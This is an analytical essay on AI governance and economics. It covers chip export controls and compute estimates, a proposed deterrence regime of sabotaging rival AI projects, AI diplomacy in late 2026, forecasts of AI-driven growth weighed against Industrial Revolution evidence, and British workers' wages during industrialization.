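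Cottier and Bye estimated from that and from Huawei's chip sales that the site had as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee. They attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia to American export controls. Huawei is also short of the fast memory its chips need, and it may struggle to close the gap by smuggling more in. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

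Cottier and Bye's estimate for the site ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. That would be precise enough to expose a secret rival to Colossus 2 but not to enforce an exact limit.

Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. ServerNews, a Russian trade site that cites the South China Morning Post, reports that rented foreign data centers will give China the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is twelve times the capacity at Horinger. But renting is easier to control than smuggling, because the owner of a data center can identify its customers and cut them off. If the United States allows chip sales to China, it could open a larger gap in the controls. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it computing power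 that it could not produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because engineers can build restrictions into them. Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that estimate their location from signal delays and shut down in countries where they aren't allowed, or that stop working unless a licensing authority renews their permission. They accept that these features would reduce smuggling but not end it.

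Falling costs are a more lasting problem. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 after one year and less than $500 after three. The estimate covers the cost of running models, and training costs may fall more slowly. Even so, a limit on chips would have to keep getting stricter to block the same ability. By contrast, the roughly 6 kilograms of plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb would still be a dangerous amount today.

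Controlling chips therefore seems useful for delaying rivals and for knowing who could train the largest models, but it can't keep a particular ability out of reach for decades the way controlling fissile material has. Governments would have to use the delay to prepare, for example by strengthening defenses against engineered diseases before models that could help make such diseases became cheap.

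### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that rivals would wait for a treaty. They argue that a country close to superintelligence threatens its rivals with disaster whether it loses control of the system, which endangers everyone, or keeps control and dominates them. They therefore expect the rivals to sabotage the project, and the threat of sabotage should discourage anyone from starting one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power can attack without being destroyed in return.

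They expect the sabotage to escalate in steps. A country would first spy on the project and then secretly interfere with it, perhaps by bribing an employee to corrupt the training data. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants would follow, then missile strikes on data centers. Burying the data centers would not help much, because construction would take three to five times as long and saboteurs could still get in through staff or software.

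*Superintelligence Strategy* borrows from nuclear arms control to keep the standoff stable. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defenses so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable, and the paper proposes similar understandings against fortifying data centers. It also recommends building data centers far from cities, and letting rivals inspect them so that nobody bombs one that only serves customers.

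MAIM is meant to discourage countries from developing advanced AI, whereas mutual assured destruction discourages them from using weapons they already have. Mutual assured destruction succeeds if nobody ever carries out the threat, but under MAIM a rival that suspects a project must attack before it is finished. The closer nuclear comparison is therefore with attacks on unfinished weapons programs, such as the Stuxnet computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges and the Israeli and American bombing of Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the United States and China do. The United States did not attack the Soviet program when it alone had the bomb, and it considered crippling China's in the early 1960s but held back.

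A nuclear launch is also hard to mistake for anything else, while a bid for superintelligence might look like an ordinary training run. AI companies already use their models to help research the next ones, so it is unclear when a rival should decide that the bid has begun. Sabotage is also less certain to work than nuclear retaliation. A company that keeps backups of its model weights might lose only weeks of progress, and then hide its project more carefully.

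Private ownership of AI makes the standoff harder to manage. Washington and Moscow each controlled their own missiles and could call each other in a crisis. An American company might begin a training run that alarmed Beijing without Washington's approval or even its knowledge. For MAIM to work, each government would have to watch its own companies closely and be able to stop them. A government with that much control might find it as easy to negotiate limits with its rival as to threaten sabotage.

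### Diplomacy in late 2026

On September 23, 2026, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Anthropic head Dario Amodei spoke at a UN Security Council meeting on AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for governments to test models and check compliance. Amodei's proposal is closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty than to Baruch's plan.

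Of the two leading countries, the United States rejected international controls on AI and China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China gives up less by supporting limits while it is behind in computing power, just as the Soviet Union gave up nothing in 1946 by proposing that everyone destroy their bombs. That doesn't prove China is insincere, and the United States could find out by making a detailed offer.

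Other governments have gone ahead without the United States. Leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures that same week, as The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports. On November 9, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six governments and ten companies, and others could still sign. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies.

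The companies that signed the Paris Call promised to disclose known risks and to have ways of shutting down their models, even during training and internal use. They also agreed to support outside testing, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that there are no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

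At a summit in Barbados on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips for countries that have few. A treaty could make access to these pools conditional on inspections, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with civilian nuclear technology.

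British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on November 30, according to his office, covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to pursue the compact. The G20 could bring in those two countries, which were missing from Paris, but it works by consensus, so either could weaken the text or block it.

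In 1946 governments owned the bombs and the plants that made them, so international control did not depend on companies signing anything. Companies now have the AI models, and their promises can be useful. For instance, a government cannot easily tell whether a company could shut down an unreleased model, so it helps if the company has agreed to make sure that it can. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, but the United States government did not. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country that gives up nuclear weapons must accept inspections of all nuclear material on its territory, including material held by private companies. No government has bound the three AI companies to their promises in this way, and any of them could back out if Google or Meta, which made no such promises, began to pull ahead. Holding all five companies to the same rules would take an American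 law or a treaty that the United States was willing to join.

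## How fast did industrialization raise growth, and could AI do it faster?

Many people at AI companies expect AI to raise economic growth far above anything rich countries have known, and they often cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. Real GDP per person, an economy's inflation-adjusted output divided by its population, has grown by about 2 percent a year in the United States for a century and a half. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects some of the forecasts. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to allow for the economy doubling in a single year in the 2030s.

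Most economists expect much less. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups still disagree widely even when they are paid to find common ground, and suggests that they may differ less over AI than over their starting beliefs. The Industrial Revolution is one source of such beliefs.

### Fifteen times as fast

Clancy (2026) reports in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* that British income per person grew by about 0.07 percent a year from 1252 to 1652 and by about 1.02 percent a year from 1850 to 1913, roughly 15 times as fast. If growth could increase 15-fold once, perhaps it could increase another tenfold, from 2 percent a year to 20.

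Doubling times make these rates easier to compare. Income growing at a rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Example | Time to double | Income after 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | Britain, 1252–1652 | 990 years | 5% higher |
| 1.02% | Britain, 1850–1913 | 68 years | Twice as high |
| 2% | United States, long-run average | 35 years | 4 times as high |
| 2.8% | Clancy's equivalent of the Industrial Revolution today | 25 years | 7 times as high |
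| 20% | Explosive growth | 3.8 years | About 350,000 times as high |

Few people who forecast 20 percent growth expect it to last a lifetime, but even ten years of it would make a country six times as rich. The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas recommend first estimating how much richer a country is likely to be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time would take growth of 4.7 percent a year, which would already be extraordinary for a rich country, and becoming ten times as rich would take 16.6 percent.

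Clancy's two periods leave out the two centuries in which most of the change happened. The St. Louis Fed (2023) reports that English GDP per person tripled between 1650 and 1850, which is growth of about 0.5 percent a year. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, find two accelerations, one before the Industrial Revolution and one after. So the growth rate took about two hundred years to rise fifteenfold, while the AI forecasts call for a tenfold rise in ten or fifteen years.

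Crafts and Mills also put trend growth before the 1660s at zero. From that starting rate, the multiple by which growth rose would be infinite, so the multiple is a poor guide to how much AI could raise growth. The fifteenfold figure is large mainly because medieval growth was tiny, and the increase was a little under one percentage point.

Growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. Some people make the broader claim that growth has accelerated throughout history as the economy got larger, and that the Industrial Revolution was one stage of this acceleration. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel checked this claim against several sets of estimates of premodern growth, including archaeological ones, and found very little support for it. The evidence for a steady acceleration before those centuries is too poor to extrapolate into the future.

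### Clancy's objection

Most people find 20 percent annual growth absurd, but those who take it seriously reply that 1 percent would have sounded just as absurd in the 1700s, and that the doubters would have been wrong. Clancy thinks the two cases are different. Single years with growth of at least 0.7 percent, ten times the medieval average, were fairly common at the outset of the Industrial Revolution, while years with 20 percent growth, ten times today's average, are much rarer. People in England in 1750 had already lived through years of growth at the later industrial rate, but hardly anyone in a rich country today has lived through a year of 20 percent growth.

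Clancy then measures the acceleration in standard deviations, which show how far growth in a typical year strays from its average. If growth in today's leading economies rose by as many standard deviations as average growth did during the Industrial Revolution, it would reach about 2.8 percent a year. That rate is far below 20 percent, but it would still be a big improvement, since income would double in 25 years instead of 35.

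This refutes the claim that people in the 1700s would have found industrial growth as hard to believe as 20 percent growth is now, but it probably understates how surprising they would have found it. In a farming country, much of the variation from year to year came from harvests and disease, and bad years soon canceled the good ones. The merchant of 1750 had seen 1 percent growth in a single year but had never heard of a country that averaged it for sixty years. A shift that looks small compared with one year's variation was therefore enormous compared with the variation between one half-century and the next.

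The 2.8 percent figure and the tenfold increase also fail the causal test, because neither calculation accounts for what raised growth in Britain. The size of English harvest failures has no bearing on what AI can do. Clancy's figure is a useful correction to the fifteenfold one, but using it as a forecast would be a mistake.

### The case for explosive growth

A better argument compares what limited growth before industrialization with what limits it today. The main constraint then was land. When population rose, each person had less land to farm, and any gain in income soon disappeared. Coal and machinery loosened this limit because a mine could supply heat that would otherwise have required a forest. Today the main constraint is people. A company can buy more machines, but it needs workers to use them, and the number of workers grows slowly. If AI could do the work, the economy could expand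 its workforce by building more computers.

Moll and Imas show that an ordinary textbook model can then produce double-digit growth. In a simple version, capital (machines, buildings and computers) grows by whatever people invest, minus whatever wears out. As long as capital needs workers, each extra machine adds less than the one before. If capital can do everything by itself, this stops being true, and output grows in proportion to capital:

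growth = (share of output invested × output per dollar of capital) − share of capital that wears out

Suppose a country invests 30 percent of its output and a tenth of its capital wears out each year. If every dollar of capital produced a dollar of output a year, the economy would grow by 0.30 × 1 − 0.10, or 20 percent. But the United States has roughly three dollars of capital for every dollar of yearly output, and at that ratio the formula gives no growth. For full automation to produce rapid growth, the AI capital must therefore also be very productive. A $50,000 computer, for instance, would have to do at least $50,000 worth of work a year, and in practice more, because AI chips go out of date quickly.

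AI might also do research. Everyone can use a new idea once somebody has found it, but finding it takes researchers, who are scarce. AI systems that could do their work would make research labor plentiful, including for research on AI itself. This is the closest causal link between the two cases, because such systems would strengthen the exchange between science and practical invention that Joel Mokyr credits with making growth last. If Robert Allen's explanation, based on wages and coal prices, is right instead, the precedent gives less support to a forecast of explosive growth.

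### What else would have to be true

Moll and Imas are very optimistic about what AI will be able to do, but they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years because it would require several conditions to hold at once. AI would have to automate work quickly across the whole economy, and automated research would have to deliver rapid advances. People would have to keep spending heavily on what AI makes, and businesses would need customers for the extra output and reasons to invest in producing it. Cyberattacks using AI would also have to do little economic damage. Moll and Imas suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, and have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

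The assumption about spending is the least obvious. When farming became far more productive, people bought more of other things, such as health care and education, where productivity rose slowly, and those sectors came to make up more of the economy. AI could similarly make software and legal advice almost free without causing explosive growth, because people would spend the savings on nurses, houses and restaurant meals. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), Diane Coyle complains that economists who study AI ask how much it will raise productivity but rarely ask what people will want the extra output for.

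By a rough calculation, the economy could produce 25 percent more if AI did a fifth of all work at no cost and the people it replaced moved into the remaining jobs. Spread over ten years, that gain would add 2.3 percentage points a year to growth, after which the boost would end. To add 10 points a year for fifteen years in the same way, AI would have to do about three-quarters of all work. Someone who thinks AI systems will do nearly every job by 2040 can therefore reasonably expect double-digit growth, but growth should be slower if a third of work stays with people because the law requires it, customers prefer it, or robots can't do it.

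Computers became much cheaper without speeding up American growth, because they did only a narrow range of work. The economist Charles Jones, quoted in the blog Conversable Economist (2026), points out that the computing power on a desk is now roughly 100 million times that of the best machines of the early 1970s. American growth stayed at about 2 percent a year throughout. Calculation became nearly free, but businesses still needed people for most other things. This is good evidence against predicting explosive growth just because AI is improving fast. It is weaker evidence against people who think AI will do those other things too.

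### Steam's slow start

Even a technology that eventually changes most of the economy may add little to growth at first. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) calculated how much steam contributed to the growth of British output per worker. For stationary engines, he multiplied the growth of steam horsepower per worker by the share of national income earned on the engines, then added the savings from cheaper steam power. He made a similar estimate for railways.

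How much a technology adds to growth depends as much on its share of national income as on how fast it spreads. From 1760 to 1800, horsepower per worker grew by 4.3 percent a year, but steam engines accounted for only about 0.1 percent of national income, so their spread added 0.004 percentage points to yearly growth. From 1870 to 1910, horsepower per worker grew a little more slowly, at 3.9 percent a year, but the engines' share of income had risen to 2.2 percent, so they added 0.09 points, about twenty times as much.

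Steam, including its effects through cheaper power and railways, added 0.01 percentage points a year to growth from 1760 to 1800 and 0.02 from 1800 to 1830. This rose to 0.20 points from 1830 to 1850 and 0.38 from 1850 to 1870, then fell to 0.21 from 1870 to 1910. Railways accounted for about two-thirds of the contribution at its 1850–1870 peak. Steam therefore took about 80 years from James Watt's patent to make a large difference to growth.

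Factory owners had good reasons to delay switching to steam. Water power was cheap where there was a suitable river, and in 1830 water wheels still supplied as much power as steam did. High-pressure steam engines were much more economical, but they needed stronger boilers, which were not good enough for textile mills until the 1840s. In 1870 mining and cotton still used almost half of all steam power, while agriculture and most services used hardly any.

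Crafts concludes that steam was never important enough to explain nineteenth-century growth by itself. The faster growth came from many inventions, in metals, machine tools, farming and chemicals as well as in power. Some people call AI a general-purpose technology like steam and also expect it to multiply growth as the Industrial Revolution did. They have to claim that AI could produce inventions in all of these fields, which would make it more like the whole Industrial Revolution than like any one of its machines. That may turn out to be right, but the history of steam doesn't support it.

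### Factories and electric motors

Electricity took about 40 years to bring large gains, half as long as steam. The first commercial generating stations opened in the early 1880s, and the large gains in American manufacturing came in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David traced the delay to the design of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Heavy machines had to stand near the shaft, regardless of the order of the work, and the shaft kept turning even when only one machine was in use. Owners often built factories with several floors to fit more machines near the shaft.

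At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, which saved little energy. The big gains came when every machine had its own small motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-story factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and repair one machine without stopping the others. But few would tear down a factory in good condition to do this, and engineers and managers first had to learn how to design the new factories.

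A business that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else resembles the factory with one big motor. An insurer might use AI to summarize each claim in seconds, but if the claim still waits two weeks for a manager's signature, customers will notice little difference. The gains come when the insurer redesigns the process and decides which claims need a manager at all. That takes longer than buying software, and regulators may have to approve it.

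The delays have become shorter, though. Crafts notes that computers and communications equipment were already adding 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever did in Britain. People at the time were still disappointed, and Crafts suggests the real puzzle is why they had expected so much.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their view of AI on this history. Their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which they also call normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products that use them and from diffusion, the spread of those products into ordinary use. Methods can improve very quickly while diffusion stays slow, because organizations change slowly and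 because mistakes in medicine or driving are too harmful to allow fast experiments. In slides presenting the argument, Narayanan wrote that AI's transformative effects would unfold "over decades" and advised governments to improve resilience and help AI spread.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too easily from claiming that AI's effects arrive gradually to concluding that AI is like earlier technologies. The effects may be gradual only at first. The reply also rejects their view that AI is just another tool, although it agrees with some of their policies.

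The objection is fair. Factories adopted electric motors slowly because people had to redesign the factories, and a motor couldn't help with that. An AI system can help redesign an office, write the software to connect its old databases and train the staff. The steps that remain slow are those that require somebody to give permission or take responsibility. A hospital can install a new diagnostic model in a day, but it may need years to find out whether patients do better and who is liable when the model is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about hospitals and courts but are less convincing about software, where a company can test a change in minutes and undo it if it fails.

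### Military power

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe extend the argument to war in *Engines of Power* (2021). Political scientists usually study particular weapons, such as nuclear bombs or aircraft carriers. Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies affect armed forces more broadly and more slowly, and that much of the effect is indirect, because these technologies make the whole economy more productive. Countries with plenty of engineers, companies and infrastructure in the new technology gain the most.

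Ding and Dafoe's main case is electricity, which gave armies and navies radio, searchlights, submarine engines and better control of gunfire over several decades. In 1904 the Russian military was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat. But Russia had a weak electrical industry and could not keep up with Britain in using electricity across its forces. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Ding and Dafoe also compare how the two countries adopted submarines, a narrower technology, to check that Russia wasn't slow to adopt everything.

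The comparison with Britain is weak evidence, because between 1914 and 1921 Russia went through a world war, a revolution and a civil war, which would have held back its electrical industry whatever the technology. The contrast with the bomb is more persuasive, because no single electrical device could have changed a country's position as the first Soviet bomb did.

If AI resembles electricity, a country that steals one excellent model will gain less than a country whose factories, laboratories and supply depots all use slightly worse ones. Ding and Dafoe therefore doubt that AI will let rising powers leap ahead of the United States. But a government could also use a new model as a narrow weapon, for example to find flaws in an enemy's computer systems within weeks, without waiting for its own economy to change. For such attacks, having the best model for a few months might matter a great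 deal.

### AI's effect on output so far

By late 2026 the improvement of AI, its adoption and its effect on the economy were moving at very different speeds.

| | Steam in Britain | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | A year's supply of one horsepower cost £33.50 in 1760 and £4 in 1910 | The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, on Epoch AI's estimate |
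| Adoption | Steam matched water power in 1830, 61 years after Watt's patent | More than a billion people use AI, four years after ChatGPT's release |
| Effect on productivity | Peaked between 1850 and 1870 | Small |

AI is improving far faster than steam or even computers did. If its cost kept falling 13-fold a year, it would fall 100 million-fold in just over seven years. Jones describes a gain of that size in computing power over half a century. Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, reports on an economics paper that estimates the American "AI economy" is growing 2,000 percent a year. Such growth can be nearly invisible in GDP because statisticians start from what customers pay, which rises much more slowly when the price of a given task falls sharply.

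Adoption has been fast too, partly because people already owned the phones and computers they needed. But it is shallow among businesses. In Britain the share of firms using AI doubled from 23 percent in autumn 2023 to 46 percent in June 2026, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Forget the hype and gloom*, but only one firm in twenty uses it extensively. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that most American firms use AI only lightly or not at all. They judge its effect on overall productivity to be small so far, and think the recent pickup in productivity probably has older causes.

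So far, AI's easiest effect on growth to measure is the construction of data centers. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that this construction had raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centers and their equipment then exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went to imported equipment, which does not add to American GDP because it is made abroad. Including the boom in AI shares, which made households richer and more willing to spend, raises the estimate to about 0.6 percent.

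The consultancy Capital Economics attributes much more growth to AI, about a third of American growth over the past year. The two estimates measure somewhat different things. Furman compares the economy with one that had no boom, and accounts for the higher interest rates that the boom causes, which discourage other investment such as housing, so his figure is the better guide to what would happen if the construction stopped.

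Both figures mostly measure spending, and neither shows how much AI has helped people work. A data center adds to GDP while it is being built, even if nobody ever uses it. Furman left productivity gains out of the estimate and calls the signs of them "debatable and not large." Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that investment will average 3.6 percent of American GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the country's canals, railroads or electrification took. British businesses could use the railways for decades, but many of the chips in these data centers will be obsolete within a few years, so investors need AI to become useful much sooner than steam did.

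Small productivity gains in 2026 don't settle the argument about explosive growth, because both sides expect them at this stage. Steam horsepower grew by more than 4 percent a year for decades before it mattered to the British economy, and AI is growing much faster from a similarly small base. Industries that have already reorganized their work around AI would be a better test, most obviously software, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. If software companies come to produce several times as much per worker, and insurers and builders follow within five years, AI will have spread its gains much faster than electricity, which took 40 years. If the gains stay in software, a forecast of 4 percent economic growth will look too optimistic.

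## Did workers gain or lose from industrialization?

British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 percent. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the slums of Manchester in the 1840s and wrote that industrialists grew rich on their workers' misery. Over the next sixty years, real wages rose by 123 percent and output per worker by 90 percent, but hardly anyone who started work in 1780 lived to see it. People who expect AI to enrich its owners long before anyone else often cite this history as a warning.

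### Why profits might have had to come first

Allen's explanation is that Britain was short of capital. The new machines let each worker produce more, but Britain had to pay for the machines and for the mills, houses and streets that went with them. Firms could rarely use more workers in place of capital, so the owners of capital earned high returns. Allen estimates that the profit rate rose from about 10 percent a year in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent by the middle of the nineteenth.

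Those profits then paid for the investment. Household budgets from the time suggest that workers on average saved nothing, while Allen estimates that capitalists saved about 20 percent of their profits and landlords about 14 percent of their rents:

investment's share of output = 0.196 × profits' share of income + 0.138 × rents' share of income

Allen estimates that profits rose from 23 percent of national income in 1780 to 38.5 percent in 1840, while rents fell from 21 percent to 12.5 percent. From these shares, Allen calculates that investment rose from 7.5 percent of output to 9.3 percent. By this estimate, every £100 that moved from wages to profits added about £20 to investment. By the middle of the century, Britain had enough capital to make full use of its new technology, and wages began to rise with output. When Allen simulated the same economy without population growth, the pause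 in wage growth disappeared, because the country no longer had to house and equip so many extra workers.

If Allen is right, higher wages before 1840 would have slowed the growth that later made workers better off. That argument doesn't carry over to AI, because technology companies can build data centers without first holding wages down. Many workers now save through pension funds, and the companies can borrow from lenders around the world.

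### The price of bread

Nobody at the time recorded an average real wage, so the economic historian Charles Feinstein estimated one. He estimated average earnings from surviving records of what manual workers earned in different occupations, then divided them by a cost-of-living index, which tracks the prices of what a typical working family bought. Allen added 14 percent to cover salaried and self-employed people, which raises the level of earnings but doesn't change their growth rate.

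Gregory Clark, the best-known optimist about wages in this period, largely agrees with Feinstein about how much money workers earned but disagrees with him about prices. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) compares estimates of real wage growth from 1815 to 1851, which are 51 percent on Clark's figures, 25 percent on Allen's and 21 percent on Feinstein's.

Much of the difference comes from how the estimates treat bread. Clark at first assumed that bread and flour took 18.5 percent of a family's budget, partly because he relied on a political pamphlet from 1734. Feinstein's index used about 30 percent, and Clark later raised his figure. Clark also estimated bread prices from wheat prices, because he suspected that bakers had lowered the quality of their loaves. Allen used the recorded prices of a standard loaf of legally defined quality. Recorded prices seem the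 better evidence, and Acemoglu and Johnson also prefer them.

Another problem is that nobody knows how many days a year a day laborer worked. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2019) avoids this problem by using the pay of workers hired by the year, and concludes that the older series underestimate incomes during the Industrial Revolution.

| Source of the estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780 to 1840 |
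|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's earnings with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

The estimate of output growth has also changed. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, revised Allen's figure from 46 percent to 39. On Allen's price index, wages therefore rose a little less than half as fast as output, rather than about a quarter as fast, while on Clark's index they rose faster than output.

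### Who got the money

Crafts has a more important objection, about what employers could afford. A cotton worker spent much of his wage on bread, but his employer paid it by selling cloth, which was getting cheaper. Crafts therefore compared pay with the prices of what Britain produced instead of what workers bought. By that measure, pay rose 44 percent between 1780 and 1840, slightly more than output per worker. Labor's share of national income hardly changed, going from 57 percent in 1780 to 59 percent in 1840. The share going to profits rose, but at the expense of landlords.

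Allen's later work supports Crafts on this point. Using contemporary tables of incomes by social class, Allen put labor's share at 56.6 percent in both 1798 and 1846. This is a problem for the explanation in *Engels' pause*, because moving £100 from landlords to capitalists adds only about £6 to investment. With Crafts's shares, the savings formula gives almost the same investment in 1840 as in 1780, although actual investment rose.

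Even so, workers needed to buy bread, not exported cloth, and their pay bought only a little more bread than before. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) attributes this to war and tariffs on imported grain, and concludes that "the villains of the Industrial Revolution were politicians, not machines." Population growth also put pressure on wages. Crafts estimates that in earlier centuries, population growth as fast as Britain's between 1770 and 1820 would have cut real wages by about 25 percent. Instead they rose by about 12 percent, so industrialization may have protected workers from a fall in wages.

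The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favors faster adoption of technology, made a similar case in December 2025. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* blames stagnant wages on debts from the Napoleonic Wars, poor harvests and slow productivity growth. These causes don't support its other claim, that wages rose sooner than pessimists think. For that it quotes a more optimistic study, apparently one from 1983 that Feinstein's estimates have largely displaced. It also treats "Engels' pause" as suspect because it assumes the phrase was Engels's own, but Allen coined it in 2009. ITIF's claim about labor's share is better supported and agrees with Crafts.

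The evidence suggests that the average worker gained slowly and that employers didn't take most of the gains. This is less alarming than Allen's original account, but not entirely reassuring about AI. If AI makes software and advertising copy very cheap, the people who produce them could keep the same share of their industry's income and still struggle to pay for rent and childcare, which AI may not make cheaper.

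### What an average leaves out

In her June 2026 Financial Times column, *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, Sarah O'Connor finds this argument over databases perplexing. She objects that the data are patchy, and that British workers then had no universal suffrage, legal trade unions or modern welfare state, so there is little reason to expect wages to behave the same way now. She also thinks the figures leave out how work itself changed, and quotes the historian E. P. Thompson, who wrote that some of the bitterest conflicts were about matters such as health, child labor and independence. She recommends the novels of the period, such as Elizabeth Gaskell's *North and South*.

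O'Connor's best example is the hand-spinners. Benjamin Schneider, a historical social scientist, found that spinning had employed nearly one in six women and children, or 8 percent of the population, before machines eliminated the occupation in a little over fifty years. The mills created other jobs, but these often went to other people. Many of the women could find only seasonal farm work, and some found none.

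She is right that no average would reveal this. But the wage series, unlike novels, can show whether the spinners were typical. Following one occupation helps show what happened to the people who lost, and the records for handloom weavers are unusually good.

### The handloom weavers

Machines at first made weavers prosperous, but later made them poor. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours. By about 1795, it took 300 hours with the latest machines. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, but people still had to weave it by hand, so merchants competed for weavers. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, calculates that weavers earned about as much as building laborers around 1770, and two or three times as much at their peak. They worked at home and set their own hours. This "golden age" lasted from about 1793 to 1814.

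High pay also gave inventors a reason to replace handloom weavers. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew nothing about machinery, patented a power loom in the 1780s and spent about £30,000 on it and its successors without making a profitable one. William Horrocks patented a better design in 1803. It averaged only 35 picks a minute (a pick is one pass of the thread across the cloth), while a good handloom weaver averaged 65. But a factory could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day and hire women to operate it for less than a handloom weaver earned. Another new machine, which prepared the yarn, let one woman and an assistant run two looms.

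Allen calculated how fast a power loom had to run to earn a normal profit. At the prices of the golden age, about 36 to 38 picks a minute were enough. If weavers had earned only a laborer's wage, cloth would have been cheaper and the loom would have needed about 64 picks a minute. In his model, power looms didn't reach that speed profitably until 1822. The weavers' high earnings therefore made a slow power loom worth building, and its owners then improved it.

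| | Handloom weavers | Their weekly pay in old pence (240 to the pound) | Power looms in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 | Very few |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 | 14,150 |
| Early 1830s | 213,000–240,000 | 75 | 100,000 |

Acemoglu and Johnson estimate that weavers' real wages fell to about a quarter of their golden-age level. According to one set of figures, a family of six near Colne, in Lancashire, could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 and had nearly 47 left for food, clothing and other needs after rent and loom repairs. By 1833 they could earn 12 shillings and had less than 8 left.

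The power loom can't have caused the whole fall in handloom weavers' pay. By 1820 their pay had already dropped by more than half, and there were still 17 handloom weavers for every power loom. Weaving was easy to learn, and the good wages had attracted tens of thousands of newcomers. Overcrowding probably lowered pay more than the power loom did at first, and the power loom then kept pay from recovering.

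Most handloom weavers stayed in the trade anyway. Some disliked factory discipline, but there were also few other jobs to move to. Cotton factories employed only 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, many of them women and children, and machines had already taken over spinning. The number of handloom weavers didn't fall below 200,000 until the mid-1830s, but by 1850 it was down to 40,000.

Employment figures don't measure pay or hours, which is a reason to be careful with one of The Economist's arguments. It points out that the number of Britons in work grew from 4.5 million to 12 million between 1760 and 1860, and that unemployment generally stayed modest. A handloom weaver in 1830 would have counted as employed, even though he worked longer hours than his father had for a fraction of the pay.

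### What made wages rise

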